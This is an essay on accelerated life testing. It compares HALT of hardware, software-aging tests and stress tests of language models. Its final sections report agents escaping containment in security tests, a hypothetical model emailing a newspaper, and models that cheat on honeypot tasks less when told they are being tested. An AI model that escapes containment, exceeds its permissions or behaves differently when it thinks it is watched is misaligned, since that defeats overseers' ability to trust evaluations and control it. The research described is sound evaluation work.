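| Heat | 12-volt output shut down at 125 °C | Limit set in software |
| Vibration | Loose screw at 30 g | Thread-locking adhesive |
| Vibration | Unstable voltage at 60 g, the destruct limit | Failed hand-soldered joint; soldering process |
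| Cycling from −70 to 125 °C | No weakness in more than 20 cycles | None needed |
| The same cycling with vibration at 40 to 60 g | Three components fell off the circuit board; trouble with the 5-volt output | Review of production; further investigation |

The engineers never found a destruct limit for heat or cold. The components fell off only under combined stress, although the earlier tests may have weakened their joints.

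### Why the limits do not give a lifetime

The converter's limits are levels of stress, not lengths of time. Its soldered joint failed at 60 g, but an airline would want to know how many flying hours the joint would last at the much weaker vibration of normal service. To work that out, an engineer would need to know how long the joint survives at several constant levels of vibration, which a HALT does not measure because it raises the stress in short steps.

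Highly accelerated life testing also produces too few failures of each kind. The standard calls for at least 5 to 10 failures for a Weibull analysis, which usually means testing 15 to 30 units for each failure mode. Temperature and vibration also acted together on the converter's three fallen components, so engineers could not tell how much each stress contributed or whether one strengthened the effect of the other.

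Even with a single stressor, usually no acceleration model fits the particular part. Hobbs describes a demonstration on aircraft equipment that had been failing in service. The manufacturer had tested it for years without reproducing the failures. Vibration at four times the specified level exposed one of the faults in ten minutes. Hobbs also says that fatigue damage grows as a power of the stress, with an exponent between 8 and 12 for most materials. If this fault was a fatigue crack, ten minutes of the test did as much damage as 1.2 years at the specified level with an exponent of 8, or about 320 years with an exponent of 12. The manufacturer did not need to know which figure was right, because once engineers could reproduce the fault, they could understand it and fix it.

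Fixing the weakness also makes prediction harder. Escobar and Meeker say that predicting performance in normal use from such test data is difficult, or at least very risky, because engineers change the design or the manufacturing process in response to the results. For example, the converter's 30 g limit applies to the version without adhesive on the screw, and no customer will receive that version.

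| | HALT | Quantitative accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find weaknesses and remove them | Estimate life in normal use |
| Knowledge needed beforehand | Which stresses may expose a weakness, and how to detect a failure | The failure mechanism, and a formula relating its speed to stress |
| Output | Failure modes, and the stress at which each appeared | A life distribution at use conditions |
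| Meaning of a pass | Nothing failed up to the highest stress applied | Estimated life meets the target, if the formula is right |

A HALT can still help engineers plan a quantitative test. For such a test, ReliaSoft recommends stresses beyond the product's specification but within its design limits, and it suggests a qualitative test for engineers who don't know those limits. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) limits quantitative tests to stresses within the specification.

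Engineers can use a General Motors procedure called calibrated accelerated life testing to estimate a product's lifetime, starting from its stress limit. They first judge the highest stress the product can bear without failing almost at once or in a way they would not expect in service. They run at least two units to failure at about 90 percent of that stress, and at least two more at a level about 10 percent lower. They use the results to choose a third level, as close to normal use as the available time allows, and run at least two units there. They extrapolate to use conditions only after checking that the same failure mode dominates at all three levels. Six units give a rough estimate at best, but the test measures lifetimes at known, constant stresses for a single design.

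### Could the failure happen in use?

After each HALT failure, engineers have to decide whether it could also happen in service. Escobar and Meeker cite a case from Wayne Nelson's textbook in which engineers made a costly effort to remove a failure mode that was caused by high stress and would never have occurred in actual use. Testers who search for prompts that make a language model misbehave similarly have to decide whether the misbehavior could also happen in ordinary use.

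The stress level alone does not show whether a fault matters. In another of the standard's examples, the output of a diagnostic system for hospitals became unstable at −20 °C. Similar problems had turned up in production at +10 °C. Without that evidence, an engineer might reasonably have ignored the result, because no hospital is as cold as −20 °C. Units differ, so a fault that appears in one unit only under extreme conditions may appear in a weaker one under mild conditions.

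Engineers therefore need to know what caused the failure. The converter's loose screw is probably relevant, since milder vibration could loosen it over a longer time, or loosen a less carefully tightened screw sooner. The converter's shutdown at 125 °C is relevant only if the converter can get that hot in the aircraft, because the software threshold that triggers the shutdown does not drift with age. In a test of hi-fi equipment, engineers had to stop at 110 °C because a test cable failed, and they learned nothing about the hi-fi from that failure.

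There is some evidence that HALT finds most of the failures that matter. For the hospital system, it revealed nine of the ten most common field failures, and the tenth was in a part that had not been in the chamber. Hobbs reports that a HALT of four units revealed, in a few weeks, 97 percent of the problems that later appeared in a 16-week test of 12 units under normal conditions. Those problems were still present in the slower test because the designers had refused to fix anything until that test confirmed it.

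But these figures give the share of real failures that HALT finds. They don't show how many of the failures HALT produces are irrelevant, which is the issue in Nelson's case. A test that found nine out of ten real failures would get the same score even if it also produced 90 irrelevant ones. Hobbs, in *Pitfalls to Avoid in HALT and HASS*, says that almost everything found in HALT shows up in the field sooner or later, but he gives no count. According to Accendo Reliability, he also founded two companies that made HALT chambers, so he had a commercial interest in the method.

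### Does removing any weakness help?

Advocates of HALT reply that engineers don't need to be certain a failure is relevant. Hobbs argues that strengthening a weak part during design is usually cheap, and that large margins lead directly to high reliability. He tells engineers to look at the failure mode rather than the stress that exposed it. He even allows stresses that never occur in service if the failures they cause also occur there.

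The standard makes a similar case by comparing two distributions, the stress that products meet in the field and the stress they can withstand. If both are normal and independent, the probability that a unit meets more stress than it can take is

P = Φ[−(μS − μL) / √(σS² + σL²)]

Here μS and σS are the mean and standard deviation of strength, μL and σL are those of the stress in use, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

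Suppose the highest temperature a unit is exposed to averages 50 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and units fail at 75 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 8 °C. About 0.4 percent will fail. If engineers replace the weakest part and raise the average failure temperature to 95 °C, only about one unit in a million will fail.

The wider margin also protects against poorer manufacturing, which matters because companies often build prototypes with special care. If mass production lowers the average failure temperature by 10 °C, failures rise to 5.6 percent with the original design but only to about 0.01 percent with the improved one. So a weakness that looks harmless in the prototype can be worth removing.

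The argument does not hold for every improvement. By the same calculation, raising the average failure temperature again, from 95 to 115 °C, would prevent at most about one failure per million units. Whether a fix is worthwhile then depends on its price. Hobbs says that Hewlett-Packard, in the 1990s, put the average cost of missing an opportunity for improvement in this kind of test at $10 million in field failures. At that figure, a $100,000 fix pays for itself if the failure has more than a 1 percent chance of reaching customers. This favors cheap fixes even when the failure's relevance is doubtful, but it does not justify a costly effort like the one Nelson described unless the engineers have good reason to think the failure is relevant. Hobbs concedes that engineers need to make only the improvements that increase field reliability or reduce cost. To identify those, they still have to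 determine which failures are relevant.

A fix can also introduce a new weakness. Hobbs describes a product whose designers added cooling fans to make it more reliable. The fans collected lint and vibrated, the vibration caused failures, and the designers added more fans. Hobbs recommended going back to one fan and cleaning it occasionally, which worked. This was not a HALT fix, but it shows that reducing one stress can increase another, which is why engineers need to retest the product after each change.

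Finally, a product that starts with a wide margin can still deteriorate slowly. Hobbs's most striking success was an electromechanical product from which engineers removed 340 design and process problems. Its mean time between failures rose about a thousandfold, to 55 years, yet it still wore out in 5 years. Both figures can be true because mean time between failures measures how rarely a product fails before it wears out. At a constant failure rate, about 9 percent of units would fail during those five years. Customers benefited greatly, but taking 55 years as the product's life would have overstated it by a factor of 11.

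### Attempts to calculate failure rates

Engineers have nevertheless tried to turn HALT results into predictions. In 2001, Electronic Design's *HALT! Time Compression in Progress* reported that test specialists were trying to work out how much stress corresponds to each 1,000 hours of normal use, and that the answer would differ for every product and application. At an engineering workshop in 2008, H. W. McLean presented a method for estimating a product's field failure rate from its HALT results.

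Others have used a HALT to justify skipping different tests. Connolly and Rose (2003) reviewed the test plan for an electronic fuze in a US Army weapon. The plan implied that a HALT during development made the usual temperature and humidity tests unnecessary. They questioned this, with good reason. The fuze contained chips in plastic packages and might spend a long time in storage, and a few days of heat, cold and vibration would barely begin the corrosion that moisture causes in such chips.

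Managers and engineers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, heavily promoted highly accelerated testing for finding weaknesses. In *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, Thomas accepts that use but examines claims that such testing can also demonstrate a certain reliability in normal use. In extreme cases, engineers make this claim after testing a minimal number of units at a single high stress and seeing few or no failures. Thomas points out that the claim depends on an assumed relationship between stress and the probability of failure.

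Suppose three units survive 100 °C, and the product never gets hotter than 60 °C in use. With 90 percent confidence, the engineers can say only that fewer than 54 percent of units would fail at 100 °C. To estimate failures at 60 °C, they have to assume how much the failure temperature varies between units. If the failure temperature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 °C, at most about one unit in 22,000 would fail at 60 °C. If the standard deviation is 20 °C, the limit is one in 36. The engineers cannot tell from three survivors which standard deviation is right. Both limits also apply only to new units, since the test does not show how the failure temperature changes with age.

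Meeker and colleagues therefore list trying to predict life from a HALT as a pitfall. Collins, Huzurbazar and Warr (2024), in *Highly accelerated life testing (HALT)*, say that the method remains controversial among statisticians, largely because engineers want to discover and eliminate failure modes, while statisticians want to estimate quantities such as the mean time between failures.

A company that has run HALTs on many similar products could compare each product's limits with its later failure rate in the field. If products with wider margins consistently failed less often, the company would have some basis for predicting the failure rate of the next one. But the prediction would depend on the field records of the earlier products, and it could be wrong for a new design with a different weakness.

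## Accelerated life tests of software: memory leaks and design faults

A failure mechanism does not have to be physical. Some programs deteriorate while they run, and engineers have used quantitative accelerated tests to predict how long such programs will keep working.

Engineers call this deterioration software aging. Trivedi (2021), in *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, describes it as a build-up of errors in a program's internal state, which slows the program and makes it more likely to fail the longer it runs. A typical cause is a memory leak, in which the program takes memory for a task and never releases it. Even if each lost piece is tiny, the program eventually runs out of memory. Trivedi attributes a six-hour outage at Amazon Web Services and a one-hour outage of Google Docs to memory leaks. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reports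 steady memory growth in most of the tested programs that language models had written, and in some written by people.

Restarting a program frees the leaked memory, so operators can prevent these failures by restarting it in time. To decide how often to restart it, they need to know how long it would run before failing. Measuring this directly may take weeks for each failure.

### A web server that leaks

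Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010), in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, tested a version of the Apache web server that leaks memory when it generates pages on request. Larger pages make it leak faster, so they used page size as the stressor. Trivedi explains that they counted a server process as failed when it grew past 100 megabytes, because 30 processes of that size would fill the memory of a typical machine. They measured life in requests served.

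The experiment consisted of 21 tests, seven at each of three page sizes above the normal 200 kilobytes (kB). The mean lives, from the smallest of these page sizes to the largest, were about 9,100, 3,700 and 2,200 requests. An inverse power law with an exponent of 2.03 fitted these results, so doubling the page size cuts life to about a quarter. The law predicted a mean life of about 36,500 requests for normal pages.

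They then ran the server with normal pages until it failed, which took about 34,400 requests on average, so the prediction was only 6 percent too long. The accelerated tests used about a seventh of the requests that 21 normal tests would have needed. Accepting this modest saving kept the extrapolation short, since life in normal use was less than four times the life in the gentlest test.

Matias, Barbetta and colleagues cut the experimental time for a web server by a factor of about 685 in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments* (2010). In an accelerated degradation test, engineers measure how fast the program deteriorates at each stress level and calculate when it would reach the failure limit. They don't have to wait for failures, but they must assume that the deterioration continues in the same way up to the limit.

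### Injecting leaks into an online bookstore

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2011), in *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures*, added a leak of their own to a standard benchmark that imitates an online bookstore, with 100 simulated customers and a 128 MB limit on the program's memory. They changed the search page so that, every few searches, it stored about 1 MB of data that the program could never reclaim. They set four leak rates by changing the average number of searches between leaks, and ran the bookstore to failure seven times at each rate. The last column below multiplies the leak rate by the mean life.

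| Leak rate (kB per second) | Shortest and longest life (seconds) | Mean life (seconds) | Memory leaked by failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 425 to 465 | 444 | 74 MB |
| 98 | 640 to 720 | 679 | 66 MB |
| 69 | 930 to 1,005 | 966 | 67 MB |
| 56 | 1,060 to 1,360 | 1,174 | 66 MB |

They also ran the bookstore for 4.6 days without the added leak, to measure how fast it used up memory on its own. The rate was 0.0121 kB per second, or about 1 MB a day. They fitted an inverse power law, assuming that the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a normal distribution. The fitted exponent was 0.90, and the predicted mean life at the normal rate was 24.4 days, with a 90 percent confidence interval from about 16 to 38 days.

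Nobody ran the bookstore to failure at the normal rate, so this prediction can't be checked against an observed life. There are reasons to doubt it. A Weibull distribution fitted the lifetimes almost as well, and Zhao and colleagues used it to report a mean life of about 10 days, although their published constants imply about 17.

The mechanism itself suggests a longer life than any of these figures. If the bookstore fails once the leak has used up a fixed amount of memory, its life is that amount divided by the leak rate, and the exponent is exactly 1. At the normal rate, 66 MB would last about 63 days. Using the fitted exponent of 0.90 instead of 1 more than halves the predicted life, because the normal leak rate is about 4,600 times lower than the lowest rate in the tests. Engineers could have used the derived exponent here, whereas for most of the physical mechanisms in earlier sections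 they could not derive one and had to rely on the fit.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2014) repeated the measurements in *Software Rejuvenation Scheduling Using Accelerated Life Testing*, this time defining failure as the moment when the program could not store another leaked megabyte and the server stopped responding. At every stress level, the leak had used between 110 and 114 MB by that moment. The fitted exponent was 0.98, and the predicted life was 88 days.

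They checked this figure with a simulation of the bookstore, in which the server lasted 87 days on average. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had set the simulated server's memory limit from the accelerated tests, and only leaked memory could make it fail. The simulated leak was also about 9 percent faster than the measured one. At the measured rate, the simulated server would have lasted about 96 days.

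### How the tests compare with the six conditions

The web server test meets the six conditions for predicting life better than the bookstore test does.

| Condition | Web server with larger pages | Bookstore with an added leak |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable failure, comparable units | 100 MB limit; program unchanged | Memory runs out; program modified |
| Mechanism known and present in use | Yes | Memory use grows, but nobody saw it run out |
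| One scale from test to use | Page size | Leak rate, with a gap of 4,600-fold |
| No new mechanism in the tested range | Similar spread of lifetimes at each level | Similar amount of leaked memory at each level |
| Justified formula | Exponent only fitted, but the extrapolation was short | Exponent of 1 follows from the mechanism; the 2011 fit gave 0.90 |
| Agreement in use | Within 6 percent | Simulation only |

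The degradation test depends on the same mechanism as the web server life test, but its failures are calculated rather than observed, so comparing them with failures in normal use is especially important.

Larger pages speed up the web server's own leak. The bookstore test instead adds a second leak and assumes that the natural one would make the program fail in the same way. This assumption holds only if the growth that Zhao and colleagues measured over 4.6 days, less than 5 MB in total, is a permanent loss that continues at the same rate for weeks, and if no other cause stops the program first. One such cause is fragmentation, in which free memory is scattered in pieces too small to use. Zhao and colleagues say they neglected such causes. The longest accelerated run in 2011 lasted 23 minutes, so a process that takes a month to stop the bookstore would have been a masked failure.

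The spread of lifetimes is also partly artificial. In the bookstore, it came largely from the random numbers that timed the added leak, so it may not match the spread among real shops with changing traffic.

Engineers who know that a program fails through a leak may still choose the wrong stressor. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) reports tests of the same language model under six server arrangements for 36 hours each. Memory leaked in all of them, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kB per hour. One simple server leaked 31 kB per hour when it was saturated with requests, but 103 kB per hour at less than a third of that load. An engineer who assumed the leak was proportional to load would have tested at high load, predicted about 9 kB per hour at low load, and overstated the server's life about 11-fold. Cotroneo and Cukic ran each arrangement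 only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

They attribute the leaks to the software around the model, because the leak rates varied widely while the model stayed the same. An accelerated test of these leaks could therefore predict when the server needs a restart, but not how often the model gives a harmful answer.

### Faults that do not wear

Many software faults have nothing to do with how long the program has been running. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a design fault is present from the start and stays there. The program fails when an input triggers the fault. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

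P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

Design faults cause failures at a constant rate, so a program that has run for a year is no closer to failure than one that has just started. A leak makes failure more likely the longer the program runs. In the Weibull curve fitted to the web server, about one process in a million fails before half the mean life, compared with 39 percent under a constant failure rate. Restarting helps with a leak, but a program with a design fault fails again after a restart if it receives the same triggering input.

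Some faults depend on timing as well as on the input. In a data race, two parts of a program use the same data at once, and the result depends on which part reaches the data first. *Stress Testing with Influencing Factors to Accelerate Data Race Software Failures* (Qiu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) proposes stress testing to bring out such failures sooner. Here too, the stress can only make the harmful order of events more frequent, since nothing wears out. Engineers need to know how much more frequent it becomes before they can calculate a failure rate for normal use.

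Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software for jobs such as flying an aircraft. Such software might need a failure probability of no more than 10^-9 on a 10-hour flight. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait that long for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say that cost rarely allows more than 10. To show with 90 percent confidence that the software meets the target, engineers would need about 2.3 × 10^10 hours of testing without a failure.

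They considered two ways around this problem. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years because rarer faults take longer to find.

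The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than there would be if failures were independent. Testing cannot establish independence for very reliable systems either. Suppose each of the three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and some two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate about 300-fold.

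### Testing faster than real time

Software that waits a long time between inputs is like the washing machine in the first section, because testers can leave out the idle time. If each test input takes R hours, the expected time to the first failure is

D = RKt / P

Butler and Finelli calculated D for a failure probability of 10^-9 over 10 hours, with 0.1 seconds of testing per input:

| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
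|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A program that receives ten inputs a second has no idle time for a test to skip. Flight control software runs at about this rate or faster, and engineers cannot slow it down for a test. The figures for slower systems are optimistic because those systems usually need more computing time for each input. Testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

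In *Using Simulation to Quantify the Reliability of Control Software*, Nutaro and Ozmen (2019) replied that computing had since changed the problem. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each copy needs surroundings to respond to, such as an aircraft in flight. They proposed simulating the surroundings and the computer while running exactly the same software as in service.

They demonstrated this with software that controls the air conditioning in a building with four zones. It keeps each zone near its set temperature while limiting how many units run at once. Nutaro and Ozmen connected it to a simulated building and gave it summer weather recorded in Chicago. Whenever the software had nothing to do, the simulated clock jumped to the next event, so 30 days of operation took 1.25 days, a 24-fold saving. They then assumed a more cautious tenfold saving and calculated the expected time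 to one failure for critical software on a 10-hour mission:

| Simulated copies | Failure probability 10^-9 | 10^-7 | 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,155 years | 1,142 years | 11.4 years |
| 100 | 1,142 years | 11.4 years | 42 days |
| 10,000 | 11.4 years | 42 days | 10 hours |

They concluded that tests for a failure probability near 10^-7 may now be feasible on large computers, and tests for 10^-6 even at real speed. This is an advance, but Butler and Finelli's main example, a probability of 10^-9, remains difficult because engineers would need about 114,000 copies running at ten times real speed to expect one failure within a year. Software that is always busy may run slower in simulation than in reality.

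More computing also does not make the test inputs resemble those in use. Nutaro and Ozmen say that their method needs a sufficiently faithful model of the surroundings, and that their calculation leaves aside the difficult problem of designing test cases. Ten thousand copies run on the same month of weather would mostly repeat one test. The Chicago test covered only summer, so it could not reveal a fault that appears when the heating comes on.

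Testers can make failures more frequent by choosing unusual inputs, but each fault then has its own acceleration factor, as each physical mechanism does. Suppose a lost sensor reading triggers one fault and a clock change triggers another. If testers make lost readings 1,000 times as common as in normal use and leave clock changes alone, the first fault appears 1,000 times as often and the second at its usual rate. To calculate failure rates for normal use, testers have to know which input triggered each failure and how often that input normally occurs.

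## Stress tests of language models resemble HALT

Statisticians who study reliability have proposed accelerated tests for AI systems too. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to make failures come sooner. Testers can raise the use rate, for example by driving an autonomous car 200 miles a day instead of 20. They can supply harder input data, such as noisy images, or the faces of identical twins for a face recognition system. They can also change the operating environment so the system faces situations outside its training data. Hong and colleagues doubt that testers can accelerate aging, because software usually does not age. The leaking programs in the previous section were an exception.

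Testers can easily raise a language model's use rate by running many copies at once. Conversations do not wear the model out, so running ten copies for a day is equivalent to running one copy for ten days. If the conversations are typical of ordinary use, the test directly estimates the failure rate in that use. But the test is slow when failures are rare. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the one-in-a-million harmful action from the first section, testers would need about three million conversations.

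Harder inputs bring failures sooner, but testers then have to convert the result into a failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose a face recognition lock opens for an identical twin in one attempt out of 10, and for a stranger in one out of a million. If twins make one in 10,000 of the unauthorized attempts, the lock will wrongly open about 11 times per million such attempts. If twins make only one in a million, it will wrongly open about 1.1 times. The manufacturer cannot determine which figure applies from a test on twins alone.

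Hong and colleagues recognize this problem. They say the key step, modeling the acceleration factor and linking test results to normal use, needs further work. They recommend a development process in which engineers test the system, find out why it failed, improve it and repeat until it is reliable enough, then keep tracking it in the field. Without an acceleration factor, the testing part of this process is much like HALT.

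Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend the proposal to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. They suggest testing agents with corrupted memory, faulty tools, targets the agent has no permission to touch, and trap content, such as a web page with hidden instructions. A trap can affect an agent long after the agent encounters it, so they want testers to examine whole tasks, not only final answers.

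These tests aim to show how performance degrades and whether safeguards detect and contain the failure. Pan and colleagues do not think current experiments on agents can support estimates of failure rates, because the experiments use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers constructed. Researchers would first have to confirm through field observations that the same mechanisms operate in use.

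### An image classifier under attack

Pan and colleagues take their laboratory example from *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (2024), in which Faddi, da Mata and colleagues tested a neural network that sorts small color pictures into ten classes. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) introduces a public collection of AI reliability data and describes the test procedure.

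The researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70 percent. They then altered pictures from another 10,000 in one of two ways to make it fail. One method shifts every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the other does this in several smaller steps. The stressor was the size of the shift, ε, which ranged from 0 to 1. In each of about 30 rounds, they attacked the classifier with a mixture of altered and unaltered pictures, counted the misclassifications and retrained it on the mixture.

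They fitted two kinds of model to the results. One predicts the total number of misclassifications by round t, and can be written as

m(t) = ω[1 − (1 − h₁)^g₁ × (1 − h₂)^g₂ × … × (1 − h_t)^g_t]

Here ω is the number of failures that endless testing would find, and h is the probability of finding any given one of them in a baseline round. The exponent g depends on the round's conditions, including ε, the mix of attacks and the learning rate (how strongly each retraining step changes the classifier). If h is constant, a round with g = 2 finds as many failures as two baseline rounds, so g works like an acceleration factor. The other model predicts the change in accuracy from one round to the next. Accuracy fell under attack, then recovered and improved with retraining.

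The result records how robustness changed during the experiment, but it does not give a lifetime in service. The exponent g converts test rounds into other test rounds. To convert them into months of use, an engineer would need to know how often people alter pictures in service, and by how much. The learning rate is undefined in service unless the classifier keeps retraining there. Retraining also changes the product after each round, as repairs do in a HALT.

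Some of the stress levels may also be irrelevant. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is common, the first method with ε = 1 sets almost every color value to 0 or 1, which erases the original picture. A failure on such an image is as uninformative about normal use as the melting of a plastic part in a test chamber.

### Injecting faults into agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that researchers introduce some faults deliberately because they are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), intercepts a language model's replies and replaces them with faulty ones before they reach the agent software. It offers six types of fault: server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut short, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect the text of a reply or its instructions to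 a tool, and can occur once, on every call, at random on 30 percent of calls, or on the first three calls, which gives 48 configurations. Another 17 configurations combine faults or place them at particular points in the task.

The researchers tested five agent systems with four language models. The table covers four of the systems. It shows how many percentage points the faults took off the share of HumanEval programming tasks each system solved at the first attempt, averaged over the fault settings.

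| Language model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

According to the project's website, the systems rank in the same order with all four models, but its figures contradict this. MapCoder always lost the most. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than AutoGen and MAD with each of the other models.

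MapCoder's weakness may come from the way it passes work from planner to coder to debugger, since a faulty reply near the start can spoil everything after it. In such pipelines, a single early fault cut the success rate by as much as 84 points. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other multi-agent systems. Designs that check and repeat their work neutralized over 40 percent of the faults that made linear designs collapse.

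Replies that were cut short did the most harm of the six fault types, and the diagnostic methods the researchers tried identified this fault only 4.3 percent of the time, according to AgentChaos's documentation. Agents usually notice a server error and try again, but a truncated reply can look complete and pass unnoticed to the next step. The researchers knew the cause because they had introduced the fault themselves, but a developer investigating a failed task in real use could easily blame the model.

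These averages give a rare fault the same weight as a common one, so they don't measure the failure rate in use. Suppose the mix of faults in service matched the mix in the test. If one task in 200 met a fault, MapCoder would fail on about 0.24 percent more tasks than without faults, and if one in 20 did, it would fail on 2.4 percent more. A company could use its server logs to measure how often each fault occurs, so this kind of test could come closer to predicting a failure rate than the classifier experiment.

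*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tried to make its mix of faults realistic by drawing on public records from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems. Because people are more likely to report some faults than others, the paper recommends using its faults to stress test a system, not to certify it.

### An automated behavioral audit

Fault injection tests whether an agent system copes with broken replies, but developers also want to know whether the model itself will do something harmful. Anthropic runs an automated behavioral audit that puts a model through many invented situations. *Section 4a*, from an unofficial summary of the company's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. For this model, Anthropic added real computer tools in a sandbox, an environment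 isolated from other systems. Extensive efforts to provoke the model drew out harmful behavior, including sexual content, fake grassroots political campaigns and answers about making illegal drugs.

The audit scores behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behavior and 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another page of the summary. These scores don't measure how often serious failures occur. If 1.4 is an average over all 2,300 sessions, it could mean that about 100 sessions scored 10 or that 920 scored 2, with the rest scoring 1 in either case. Even a count of the serious failures would give a rate only for scenarios like these, which testers chose because they might cause trouble.

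Anthropic mostly reports the results as comparisons. In July 2026 it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and in September it reported a slight regression in misaligned behavior for Claude Mythos 5.1. Comparing models requires less information than estimating their failure rates. But comparisons can still mislead, as a test at a single high temperature can, because a model that does better in extreme scenarios may do worse in ordinary ones.

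All three tests find weaknesses, as a HALT does, and none gives a failure rate in use without further information.

| | Classifier | Fault injection | Behavioral audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers made harsher | Changes to the pictures | Number and type of faulty replies | Situations that invite misconduct |
| What they found | How far accuracy fell and recovered | Fragile pipelines; truncated replies that pass unnoticed | Kinds of harmful behavior; differences between models |
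| What a rate in use would also require | How often people alter pictures, and by how much | How often each fault occurs | How often such situations arise, and how the model acts when it does not suspect a test |

### Extreme scenarios

A harsh scenario, like the overstress in Nelson's case, may cause a failure that would never occur in service. Suppose auditors tell a model to act boldly and give it access to its employer's email and proof that the employer is poisoning a river, and the model writes to a newspaper. Few users will create that situation. The result matters more if the model also contacts outsiders when the evidence is weak and nobody has told it to be bold, which testers can check by making the scenario milder in steps.

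Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Fremont and colleagues that compared simulated tests of self-driving cars with tests on a track. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5 percent were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 percent of the safe ones were safe there too. A track is not a public road, but testers could begin to measure the relevance of simulated failures with comparisons like this.

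Removing safeguards also makes a test less like normal use. Pan and colleagues point to security evaluations in 2026 in which testers had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards, and agents got past their containment and affected real systems. The frequency of such events in those tests is weak evidence of how often they would happen to customers who keep the safeguards on. But testers could not dismiss the behavior as an artifact, because it affected real systems outside the test.

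### Models that recognize the test

A language model may also recognize that it is being evaluated, which is called test awareness, and behave differently as a result. Test awareness may be explicit in the model's output or reasoning, and researchers can also look for signs of it in the model's internal activity.

Both kinds of evidence have grown stronger in recent models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same unofficial summary, reports that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but the effects on behavior had so far been modest.

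In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the behavioral audit, an investigator examined each transcript using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far test awareness had influenced the model. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked awareness to a specific choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

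These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The direction matters because a model that expects to be graded may behave better than it would in use, while one that thinks nothing is at stake may take risks it would otherwise avoid. One way to measure the effect is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and rerun the same scenarios. Anthropic used such a method on Claude Mythos Preview.

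Another way is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment with a honeypot, a task that tempts a model with an obvious way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

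The experiment was small, with a single honeypot, and peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. Still, a fall from 34 to 7 percent is a large effect for one sentence. The true effect of awareness may be larger, because the model may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. The effect also differed between versions. Testers who used the effect measured on Fable 5.1 to correct results for Fable 5.2 would have expected the line to reduce cheating by a factor of 1.1, but it reduced cheating by a factor of about 5.

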